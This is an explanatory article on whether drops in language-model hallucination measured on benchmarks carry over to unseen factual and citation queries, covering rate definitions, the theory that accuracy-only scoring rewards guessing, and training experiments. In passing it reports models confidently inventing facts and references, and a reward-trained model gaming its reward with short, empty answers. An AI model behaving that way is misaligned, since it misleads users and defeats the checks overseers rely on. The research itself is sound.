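# Whether reductions in hallucination on benchmark prompts transfer to unseen factual and citation queries

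## What counts as a fabricated answer, and what it means for a reduction to transfer

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. These models sometimes produce false statements that sound as fluent and assured as their true ones, which researchers call hallucination, or fabrication. Developers often report that a new model hallucinates less than the one before it, usually based on running both models on a fixed set of questions. Whether the improvement also appears on other questions depends in part on what one counts as a hallucination and which of several rates one computes.

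In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-source model, for the birthday of their paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year. The birthday question is a factual query, while the dissertation question is close to a citation query, where a wrong answer sends the reader looking for a work that does not exist. A birthday is also an arbitrary fact that can't be worked out from anything else about a person, so a model whose training data didn't include the date can only guess or decline.

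### Hallucination and abstention

OpenAI's summary of the paper *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". This definition covers invented references as well as wrong dates, regardless of what caused the falsehood.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition. It limits the word to output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text in the prompt, and treats "factuality" as a different problem. In its example, someone asks a model in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. The model's training data stop in September 2023, and it names Tokyo. The user gets a wrong answer, since Paris had hosted the Games by then, but *HalluLens* would not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data.

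In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue that the rival definitions all compare the model's claims with a specified account of what is true, and add a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Suppose a prompt includes the statement that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. A researcher who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, but one who studies general question answering would not. Liu and colleagues then ask what a technique that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has reduced, and whether anyone should expect the gain to transfer to another setting. This ambiguity is a fairly mild problem for birthdays and references, because the public record settles most cases, but a larger one for facts that change over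 time.

The alternative to fabricating is abstention, in which the model says it does not know, but evaluators have to decide which responses count as abstentions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that people wrote to be hard for the models of the day. Their grader marks an answer incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge. A response that names the right footballer but adds that another may have scored too counts as wrong. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in health assistants, uses a simpler method, detecting refusals by matching common phrases of doubt. Under that method, a model could improve its score merely by declining in words that the matching rule recognises.

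### One set of answers, several rates

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with an agreed method of grading. Suppose a model gets 45 of a benchmark's 100 questions right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 50. Its error rate, the share of all questions it answers wrongly, is 5%. Its conditional hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it either got wrong or abstained on, which is 5 out of 55, or 9%. Of the 50 questions it answered, it got 10% wrong.

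All of these measures are legitimate, but the literature uses "hallucination rate" for more than one of them. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) and OpenAI's SimpleQA reporting use it for wrong answers as a share of all questions. *MedMemoryBench* uses it for the conditional rate. So do Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, a 6,000-question benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with the small difference that they also include partly correct answers in the denominator.

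The conditional rate is useful because it isolates a model's tendency to guess. On AA-Omniscience in 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) both answered 39% of questions correctly, but Grok 4's conditional rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. However, the rate can rise even when a model becomes strictly more useful. If the model in the example learned the answers to 30 of the 50 questions on which it had abstained, it would have 75 right, 5 wrong and 20 abstentions. Its error rate would stay at 5%, but its conditional rate would rise from 9% to 20%.

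A comparison OpenAI published in 2025 shows how much the choice of metric matters. It tested o4-mini, a small reasoning model, against its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA. The older model answered 24% of the questions correctly and the newer one 22%, so accuracy alone would rank o4-mini slightly higher. But o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for that release, gives the same figures and states that the models had no web access.

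| Rate | Calculation | The 100-question example | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 45% | 24% | 22% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 5% | 75% | 26% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 9% | 99% | 33% |
| Wrong among answers given | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 10% | 76% | 54% |

The newer model's error rate was 65% lower than o4-mini's. Among the answers each model gave, the share that were false fell by only 28.5%, and more than half of the newer model's answers were still false. The gain was still real. If o4-mini had withheld about half its answers at random, it would have answered roughly 12% of the questions correctly and 36% incorrectly. The newer model kept nearly all of o4-mini's accuracy and gave fewer wrong answers than that, so it abstained mostly on questions it would otherwise have answered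 incorrectly.

Longer answers need other measures, because one response may contain many claims. The claim-level rate is the share of individual claims that are false, and the response-level rate is the share of responses with at least one false claim. The two rates can differ widely. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, about 18% of ten-claim responses will contain at least one false claim. Shortening the responses to five claims lowers that figure to about 10%, even though each claim is still just as likely to be false.

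OpenAI reported both rates for gpt-5-thinking and its predecessor o3, on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations and with web browsing on. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart accompanying the GPT-5 card, shows that the claim-level rate fell from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, and the response-level rate from 22.0% to 4.8%. The claim-level rate includes minor errors, but the response-level rate counts only responses with a major one. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defined the response-level rate as the share of responses with any error, so the two response-level rates are not directly comparable.

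### Transfer and the transfer ratio

Transfer is the extent to which a reduction measured on one set of prompts also appears on held-out prompts, which are prompts the developer did not use for training, tuning or selection. Selection is the easiest of these uses to overlook. A team that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark score has used the benchmark to develop the model, even if none of the ten trained on its questions. The best score is probably due partly to luck on those particular questions.

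One simple measure of transfer is the transfer ratio, which divides the relative reduction on unseen prompts by the relative reduction on the benchmark. For example, if a new model lowers the hallucination rate from 40% to 10% on the benchmark (a 75% cut) and from 30% to 20% on unseen prompts (a 33% cut), the ratio is 0.33 ÷ 0.75, or 0.44. A little under half of the proportional improvement carries over. In this example, the unseen prompts are easier than the benchmark for the old model but harder for the new one, a reversal that the benchmark score alone would not show.

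A ratio of 1 means that the rate fell by the same proportion on both sets. Zero means no improvement on unseen prompts, and a negative value means that the rate there rose. The ratio can also exceed 1. It is unstable when the benchmark reduction is small, because a point or two of noise in the denominator can double or halve it. The ratio also does not measure the remaining risk, since two models can both have a ratio of 1 while one fabricates on 2% of unseen prompts and the other on 30%.

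The numerator and denominator must also measure the same thing. On SimpleQA, without web access, gpt-5-thinking had an error rate of 40% against 46% for o3, a relative reduction of 13%. On the conversation-like prompts, the claim-level error rate fell by 65%. Dividing 65% by 13% gives a ratio of 5, which would suggest that the gain was five times larger outside the benchmark. But browsing was on only in the second test, which measured errors per claim rather than per question, so the ratio is not evidence for or against transfer.

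Even a clean ratio applies only to the unseen prompts used to calculate it. Held-out prompts from the same source as the benchmark test a narrow kind of transfer, because users ask more varied questions. Distribution shift is a difference between tested and later prompts in topic, rarity of the fact, wording, task or length of conversation. Wording alone can matter a good deal. In *PhantomBench* (2026), six main models answering questions about made-up concepts hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what the concept meant, but in 16.2% when asked whether it existed. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) calls such variation across prompts, runs or contexts factual instability, and notes that a model can have a lower headline rate and still be unreliable on some kinds of query.

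Benchmark developers have been fairly open about these limits. Wei and colleagues left open whether models that give better short answers also give better long ones. Jackson and colleagues warn that their grouping of models by reliability may not hold for easier or harder question sets.

### Four ways a rate can fall

How far a reduction transfers probably depends on how the developer achieved it. A hallucination rate can fall because the model knows more, abstains more, looks things up, or has learned the test items. A lower rate alone could reflect any mixture of these causes, but accuracy and abstention rates help narrow them down. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, accuracy stayed flat while abstentions jumped, which suggests that the model got better at choosing when to abstain rather than gaining knowledge.

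New knowledge should transfer to the facts the extra training covered and to whatever follows from them. It may not transfer to other arbitrary facts, since learning one person's birthday doesn't help with another's.

Abstention could transfer much further, because a model with some general sense of what it knows can apply it to untested questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about entities in a knowledge graph, shows how much abstention can lower the hallucination rate. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave descriptions that matched the right entity in 38.8% of cases, but the Llama model abstained far more and hallucinated on 30% of questions, against 59% for Gemma. However, this caution can be indiscriminate. In *PhantomBench*, models that often abstained on made-up concepts also tended to abstain on real ones. Such caution may transfer very well as a lower error rate,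 but the model would also withhold answers it could have given. Three of the models in *KGHaluBench*, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined to answer about half the questions or more.

Reductions in hallucination that come from looking things up transfer only to queries where the search tool is available and the answer can be found. ChatGPT had browsing on by default when GPT-5 came out, but OpenAI noted that many queries from outside developers' software used no browsing tool. How a model behaves when search fails is a separate question. OpenAI tested this for GPT-6 Astra by setting a task that would normally need search and making the tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as Astra.

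If a model hallucinates less on a benchmark because it has memorised the test questions, the reduction should not transfer to unseen queries at all. Developers collect training text from the public web, where benchmarks are also posted, so test questions can end up in a model's training data unintentionally. Bang and colleagues concluded that this had happened to TruthfulQA, a widely used test of common misconceptions, and had helped push scores to the ceiling. Their own benchmark generates new questions for each evaluation, so a model cannot do well by memorising an old set.

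## What theory predicts about facts a model was never tested on

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to match a very large collection of text, which produces a base model that assigns a probability to every passage it could write. In post-training, developers adjust the base model so that it follows instructions and makes fewer false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that some errors are statistically unavoidable in a base model, even if its training text contains none, and that benchmark scoring then discourages developers from removing them during post-training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised this argument for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The theory also has fairly direct implications for which reductions in hallucination should carry over to untested facts.

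### From judging statements to writing them

The argument starts with judging whether a given statement is valid, a task that looks easier than writing one. Each plausible statement, such as a birthday in a fixed format, is either valid or an error, and "I don't know" counts as valid. In the test, half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used as the classifier because it assigns a probability to each statement. A statement is labeled valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

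A model that does badly on this test will also write errors. One reason is that a false statement above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E| of being written, but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. This kind of mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the rate of written errors as to the rate of test mistakes.

Suppose some true statements fall below the threshold. If the model is well calibrated, it gives its low-probability statements about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. The true ones can account for only a little of this total, since each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to false statements.

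Adding the two cases together gives the main theorem:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate here is the share of the model's output that is false. |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| is the number of errors. A question about one person's birthday has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 errors, so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. With many questions, the theorem uses the largest number of valid responses to any question, divided by the smallest number of errors for any question.

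The last term, δ, measures calibration at the threshold, as the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that does. Pretraining should keep δ small. If it were large, the model could fit its training text better just by scaling all the above-threshold probabilities up or down together, and training usually finds improvements that simple. A small δ is a weak requirement, though, because a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero without having learned anything.

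The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Neither assumption is realistic, but Kalai and colleagues expect real conditions to raise the error rate. The proof does not depend on the model's architecture.

The theorem allows for language models that never hallucinate. One example is a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know". The bound doesn't rule this out because the program abstains far more often than the training text does, which makes δ large. This is why Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, said in a December 2025 talk on the paper that post-training could in principle bring the rate down to zero.

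### Facts with no pattern

The bound matters only where true and false statements are hard to tell apart. Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn from examples, whereas birthdays follow no pattern. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved a first version of the result for such arbitrary facts, and the later papers extended it to cover questions and abstentions.

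The result depends on the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of training statements. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items appeared exactly once, many others probably did not appear at all.

Suppose a training set contains 20 statements about birthdays. Ana's birthday appears six times, Ben's five times, Chloe's three times and Dev's twice, while Eva's, Finn's, Gita's and Hugo's appear once each. Four of the 20 statements are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%. Turing's method estimates that about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people who are not in the training set. Suppose a model has memorised all eight birthdays and is asked questions in the same proportions as the source. It will answer about 80% of them correctly.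 It can only guess on the other 20%, and will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so its error rate is just under 20%.

In this example the errors fall on people who never appeared in the data, not on the four who appeared once. The number of singletons only indicates how many people are missing. A real model may also fail to memorise something it saw only once, which would add errors.

The full theorem for arbitrary facts allows for chance. With N training statements, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

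error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 20 statements, the third term is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing. With 100 million, that term is about 1.5%, so a singleton rate of 20% gives a floor of about 18% if δ is zero. This is the basis for the main example in both papers, in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once and a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. A calibrated model can come close to this floor. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a learner that memorises every answer it has seen, guesses evenly on the rest, and has an error rate close to the bound. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained small models and found that hallucination rose with the singleton rate.

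The 20% figure depends on which questions people ask. In the example, people whom the source mentions often also get more questions. If the source covers 40 people and a tester asks about each of them once, 32 of the 40 questions concern people missing from the training set, and the same model gets about 80% wrong. One model can therefore have very different error rates on a benchmark of obscure people and a benchmark of celebrities. Models seldom get country capitals wrong, but training data repeat these facts many times, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the bound is uninformative.

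Citations fit this account less well. Kalai and colleagues point out that references should have a low singleton rate, meaning that few appear only once in the training data, because the same article may be mentioned on an author's web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other papers. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest this may be because of how a neural network represents publications, since it stores titles less reliably than a database would.

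Their simplest example of this kind of fault is a trigram model, an old type of program that chooses each word based only on the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the program has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". It must make errors at least half the time on these prompts, however much text it was trained on. If invented references have a similar cause, a better model could also reduce them on untested topics. This prediction is more hopeful than the one for birthdays, but neither paper measures how much of the citation problem comes from this kind of fault.

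### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", and various methods do reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring discourages models from abstaining. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so guessing always has the higher expected score, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contained some hallucination.

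Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models, training data and methods. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still raises the expected score whenever a search fails to find the answer.

The standard remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some school and university entrance exams have done. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model has a probability c of being right, answering earns an average of c − (1 − c)L points. This is better than abstaining only when c is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of L = t/(1 − t) therefore makes answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence threshold t.

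At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being correct gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. At 75%, answering and abstaining score the same on average. An evaluator can create the same incentive by giving 0.75 points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer.

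The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. The table below applies four penalties to OpenAI's SimpleQA results for o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong) and gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong).

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | o4-mini, points per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |
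| 0.9 | 9 | −651 | −212 | 0 |

The newer model scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points. At the three thresholds above zero, though, it would have done even better by never answering. The comparison is a little unfair to both models because the prompts didn't state the penalties. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which the prompt states how the grader will score errors and abstentions. They would add these instructions to existing, widely used benchmarks rather than create more hallucination benchmarks, which few leaderboards include.

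### Learned facts and learned abstention

The supplement's proof shows why, in theory, learning some arbitrary facts does not help a model answer questions about others. What a model learns in training is independent of any answer missing from the training data, as if someone had chosen the missing birthdays after training ended. Neither greater skill nor more practice on other people's birthdays could therefore help the model guess them.

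Suppose a model guesses the birthdays of 10,000 people who were not in its training data, and its developer then teaches it the birthdays of the 1,000 who make up the benchmark. The error rate on the benchmark falls from nearly 100% to zero. The error rate for the other 9,000 people doesn't change, so the transfer ratio is zero. Training on much more text might reduce errors for them too, but only for those whose birthdays appear in it. Other facts are usually less independent than birthdays. For example, a scholar's field narrows down the likely titles of their dissertation, although rarely enough to identify the right one.

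Abstention is different because the same rule, such as answering only when more than 75% likely to be right, applies to every fact. If the developer in the example had taught the model to recognise names it knew nothing about, and this worked equally well for all 10,000 people, the error rate would fall by the same proportion on the benchmark and outside it, giving a transfer ratio of 1. Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioural calibration for the ability to adjust abstention correctly to any stated threshold. It differs from a small δ, which only means that the model's probabilities resemble those of its training text. A model that never hallucinates would need a large δ, but it could still be excellent at telling when it is right.

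The theory doesn't show that a model's confidence will be accurate on new topics, even if the model is well calibrated on average. A model could report 80% confidence on every question in two subjects, but be right 95% of the time in one and 65% in the other. Over equal numbers of questions from both, it would be right 80% of the time and look perfectly calibrated. If it answers whenever its confidence is above 75%, it will answer every question. A benchmark drawn from the stronger subject would then show an error rate of 5%, while users asking about the other subject would get wrong answers 35% of the time.

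Some evidence suggests that models' confidence is unreliable even on familiar questions. Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with the scoring rule in the prompt. The models responded to the instructions, generally abstaining more as the stated threshold rose. But when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores, because they answered too many questions on which they were less likely to be right than the threshold required. The transfer of abstention therefore depends on models judging how likely they are to be right, which these four could do only in part. The 2025 paper also reprints OpenAI's calibration results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, but became less so after reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training.

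### Objections and replies

Several critics accept the mathematics but question how much it explains. In *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a set of slides for a Stanford reading group, Haupt (2025) found it convincing that δ and |V|/|E| are small, but was less sure that valid statements are hard to tell from errors in practice. If they are easy to tell apart, the bound is true but explains few errors. The singleton theorem resolves this doubt for wholly arbitrary facts, because no classifier can identify a birthday it has no information about. For other kinds of fact, including references, researchers would have to measure the difficulty.

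*Paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a LessWrong post on the paper's abstract and introduction, also doubts that random facts are the main cause. It suggests instead that post-training graders, whether people or programs, cannot always spot a plausible falsehood and end up rewarding it. Its author also asks why, if benchmarks reward guessing, leading models hallucinate less than they used to while their benchmark scores keep rising. When the author repeated the birthday question, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both answered that they did not know. This is a fair objection to a strong version of the theory, in which scoring alone determines behaviour. The *Nature* version of the paper acknowledges that hallucination rates have fallen substantially, and its argument requires only that further reductions put a developer at a disadvantage on accuracy scores.

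*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues blame hallucination on both missing knowledge and the incentive to answer anyway, but do not measure their effects separately. It presents its own experiments as a complement to the theory rather than a correction. The distinction between the two causes matters for transfer because teaching a model missing arbitrary facts helps only with those facts, while changing the incentive could affect every topic.

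Abstention also cannot help when a model is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues agree that better calibration helps, but argue that it does not fix errors that come from a false internal picture of the world. For example, a model that has absorbed a common misconception may state it with high confidence. Other wrong answers don't come from missing knowledge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) rewords questions and separates errors that at least one rewording corrects from those that none corrects. In the first case, the model could produce the right answer but did not do so for the original wording. The simple model of arbitrary facts, where an answer is either in the training data or not, does not account for such errors. An improvement on them might transfer to new facts and still fail when a user phrases the question differently.

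Critics also worry about the downsides of frequent abstention, and Kalai and colleagues give figures on these. In one test, each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. With no scoring rule in the prompt, this lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. The share of wrong answers fell by much more. GPT-5 went from about 49% right and 44% wrong to 42% right and 14% wrong. Whether fewer errors justify the lower accuracy depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, so a single penalty for wrong answers cannot suit both.

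Separate theoretical work suggests that a ban on errors may unavoidably limit what a system can produce. It studies algorithms that see examples from an unknown formal language and must produce new valid strings. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that an algorithm allowed to keep making errors forever, even at a rate that shrinks to zero, can handle collections of languages that no algorithm can handle if it must eventually stop making errors. The permitted error rate also affects how much of the language the algorithm can cover. The setting is abstract, and the results give no figure for a chatbot.

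The last major doubt is whether developers would adopt the new scoring and whether that would be enough. The *Nature* paper cites one example of such scoring, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that deducts a point for each wrong answer. But a developer could change how it scores every benchmark and still train its models to sound sure, because benchmarks are not the only source of the incentive to do so. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, and reward models trained on those ratings learn to favour such answers too. Automated judges also tend to favour longer answers, even ones with errors.

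Open rubrics address one practical objection, that a cautious model looks worse on a leaderboard. In a new run on SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly under ordinary prompts, against 20.6% for o4-mini. When the prompt said that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and overtook o4-mini, which scored 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Its usual caution therefore meant about 6 fewer correct answers and about 56 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

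However, the paper acknowledges that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. A model could learn to abstain well when a prompt states the penalty but keep guessing when it doesn't. In a small example from the LessWrong post, DeepSeek's chatbot invented a birthday three times in a row when the prompt asked it to answer if it knew, but admitted that it did not know once the prompt explicitly offered that option.

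## Training experiments that test on held-out questions

In theory, a model that learns to abstain from answering can also do so on facts not covered in training, provided it can estimate how reliable its answers are on new topics. Researchers have tested this by training openly available models to fabricate less on one set of questions, then measuring their answers on another. Fabrication usually falls on the second set too, but the size of the reduction varies considerably, even between models trained the same way. Some of the largest reductions come with a large loss of correct answers.

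### Steering a model towards abstention

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) at Meta developed CASAL, a method that acts on a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. They first had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answer each question ten times. They classed a question as known if at least seven answers were right and as unknown if at least seven were wrong, and dropped the few in between.

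Next, they recorded the activations of one layer at the end of each question and averaged them separately for known and unknown questions. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that separates known from unknown questions. They then retrained part of that layer to move its activations further towards the "unknown" side when the model lacked the answer, which makes it abstain, and further towards the "known" side when it had the answer, which makes it respond. The method did at least as well with 640 training examples as standard methods did with 12,800.

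The hallucination rate in this study is the share of unknown questions that the model tries to answer. Training on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with short answers, lowered the rate on that set from 48.2% to 18.2%. On EntityQA, a separate set of questions about songs, films, cities and players, the rate fell from 50.7% to 11.7%. The relative reductions are 62% and 77%, which gives a transfer ratio of about 1.2. Accuracy on known EntityQA questions stayed at about 96%, and refusals of them rose only from 12.9% to 13.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on written examples also lowered the EntityQA rate, to 23.1%, but that model refused 30% of the known questions and its accuracy on them fell to 81%.

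The baseline figures for EntityQA are doubtful, however. The hallucination rate of 50.74% and accuracy of 95.82% are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for the web portion of TriviaQA, and another of its tables puts baseline accuracy on EntityQA at 88.59%. This looks like a copying error. It would not affect the final hallucination rate of 11.7%, but it makes the size of the fall, and therefore the transfer ratio, uncertain.

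Oddly, transfer was weaker in one test between two parts of the same data set than in a test on a different data set. Yang and colleagues trained on the Wikipedia portion of TriviaQA, and the rate fell by 58% on that portion and 36% on the web portion, a ratio of 0.63. The ratio was 0.98 between two groups of questions from PopQA, which asks about things like a film's director or a person's birthplace.

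The make-up of EntityQA may explain some of this. Llama-3.1-8B could not correctly answer 86% of its questions, compared with 22% of TriviaQA's. Yang and colleagues took EntityQA from research on whether models recognise the names of people and things. In a question about an obscure song, the unfamiliar title is a strong clue that the model can't answer correctly. Many trivia questions lack this clue because they mention only familiar things and the unfamiliar part is the connection between them.

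The scoring is also crude. A program counts a response as an abstention if it contains a phrase expressing doubt anywhere. It checks separately for the correct answer, so a response can count as both correct and an abstention, which is why the figures above for known EntityQA questions add up to more than 100%. In one sample response, the model wrote that it could find no popular song called "I Wanna Be A Hippy", then suggested that the user was thinking of one by Technotronic. The song is by Technohead. A human grader would probably call that response a hallucination, however the program scored it.

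### Teaching a model to check its answers

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, used a method called VeriFY to train a model to question its own answers. They built the training examples from TriviaQA. The model answers a question, and a larger model then writes a second question that asks about the same fact from another angle. For instance, if the model had named Toronto as the capital of Canada, the second question might ask which city houses the Canadian parliament. The model answers this without seeing its first answer, then tries the original question again. The example ends with an answer if the model's two answers to the original question agree, and with an abstention if they conflict.

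Such examples contain many wrong answers, and a model trained on them might learn the errors. Altinisik and colleagues therefore kept the wrong answers in the text but did not train the models to reproduce them. They trained eight models with between 2 and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and tested them on three other data sets. HotpotQA requires combining several facts, NQ-Open contains questions people typed into Google, and FreshQA asks about facts that change over time.

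The table below gives the results for two of the models, as shares of all questions, with the transfer ratio calculated from the error rates.

| Model | Test set | Wrong, before → after | Right, before → after | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 22.0% → 9.7% | 77.0% → 74.3% | (training source) |
| Gemma-2-9B | HotpotQA | 46.7% → 23.7% | 37.0% → 30.2% | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-9B | NQ-Open | 43.2% → 24.3% | 49.7% → 43.7% | 0.78 |
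| Gemma-2-9B | FreshQA | 44.0% → 27.6% | 44.0% → 38.4% | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 14.8% → 10.1% | 79.9% → 75.0% | (training source) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 32.4% → 30.2% | 32.2% → 30.4% | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Open | 33.2% → 27.3% | 64.7% → 56.6% | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | FreshQA | 44.8% → 36.2% | 37.4% → 35.0% | 0.60 |

For Gemma-2-9B, most of the reduction carried over to HotpotQA, but the model lost about 18% of its correct answers there, compared with about 4% on TriviaQA. Its abstentions were still well chosen. If it had abstained on the same number of HotpotQA questions at random, it would have had about 24% right and 30% wrong, almost the reverse of its actual result.

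Llama-3.1-8B did much worse on HotpotQA. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have left it with 30.2% right and 30.4% wrong, so its learned abstention was practically no better than chance. The other seven models had transfer ratios of roughly 0.85 to 1.0 on HotpotQA. One of them, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, had abstained even more often than Llama-3.1-8B before training, so neither the model family nor a high starting rate of abstention seems to explain the failure. A developer could not have predicted it from the TriviaQA results.

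Altinisik and colleagues also tested a simpler method, knowledge probing, which trains a model to reply "I don't know" to the questions it got wrong. This reduced Gemma-2-9B's error rate by 69% on TriviaQA and by 82% on HotpotQA, from 46.7% to 8.5%. The transfer ratio of 1.2 looks better than VeriFY's, but the model also answered fewer HotpotQA questions correctly, down from 37.0% to 15.7%.

VeriFY training examples made from one model did not work well for models from other families. Gemma-2-2B abstained on 25% to 28% of TriviaQA questions when trained on its own examples, but on only 4% when trained on Qwen2.5-3B's. Examples from a model in the same family worked much better in three of the four pairings tested, but Gemma-2-2B still abstained on only about 4% of questions when trained on Gemma-2-9B's. Altinisik and colleagues suspect that model families represent uncertainty differently.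 The examples may also transfer poorly because they reflect which questions one model can answer correctly, and that is a poor guide to when another should abstain.

### Rewarding responses that contain no errors

Both of these methods trained models on trivia questions. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, instead used prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, which has a model write several responses to a prompt and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

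Chen and colleagues saved up to ten relevant web pages for each prompt. A larger model compared each response with passages from these pages and gave it a reward of 1 if it found no contradictions, or 0 if it found any. They call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A response that admits ignorance contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer, and a model trained on this reward alone could do very well by always abstaining. To discourage this, they also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which favours keeping answers that were already right. When they set this penalty too low, the model learned to give very short and uninformative responses.

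They trained two Qwen3 models and tested them on four other datasets. Two require long answers, with biographies in one and descriptions of varied subjects in the other, WildHallucinations. The remaining two, PopQA and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), require short answers.

| Test set | Measure | Qwen3-8B, before → after | Qwen3-4B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | false claims ÷ all claims | 76.2% → 45.8% | 81.9% → 46.5% |
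| WildHallucinations | false claims ÷ all claims | 47.6% → 29.2% | 50.5% → 28.9% |
| PopQA | wrong ÷ all questions | 71.2% → 26.8% | 82.2% → 46.6% |
| GPQA | wrong ÷ all questions | 50.0% → 28.3% | 55.1% → 37.3% |

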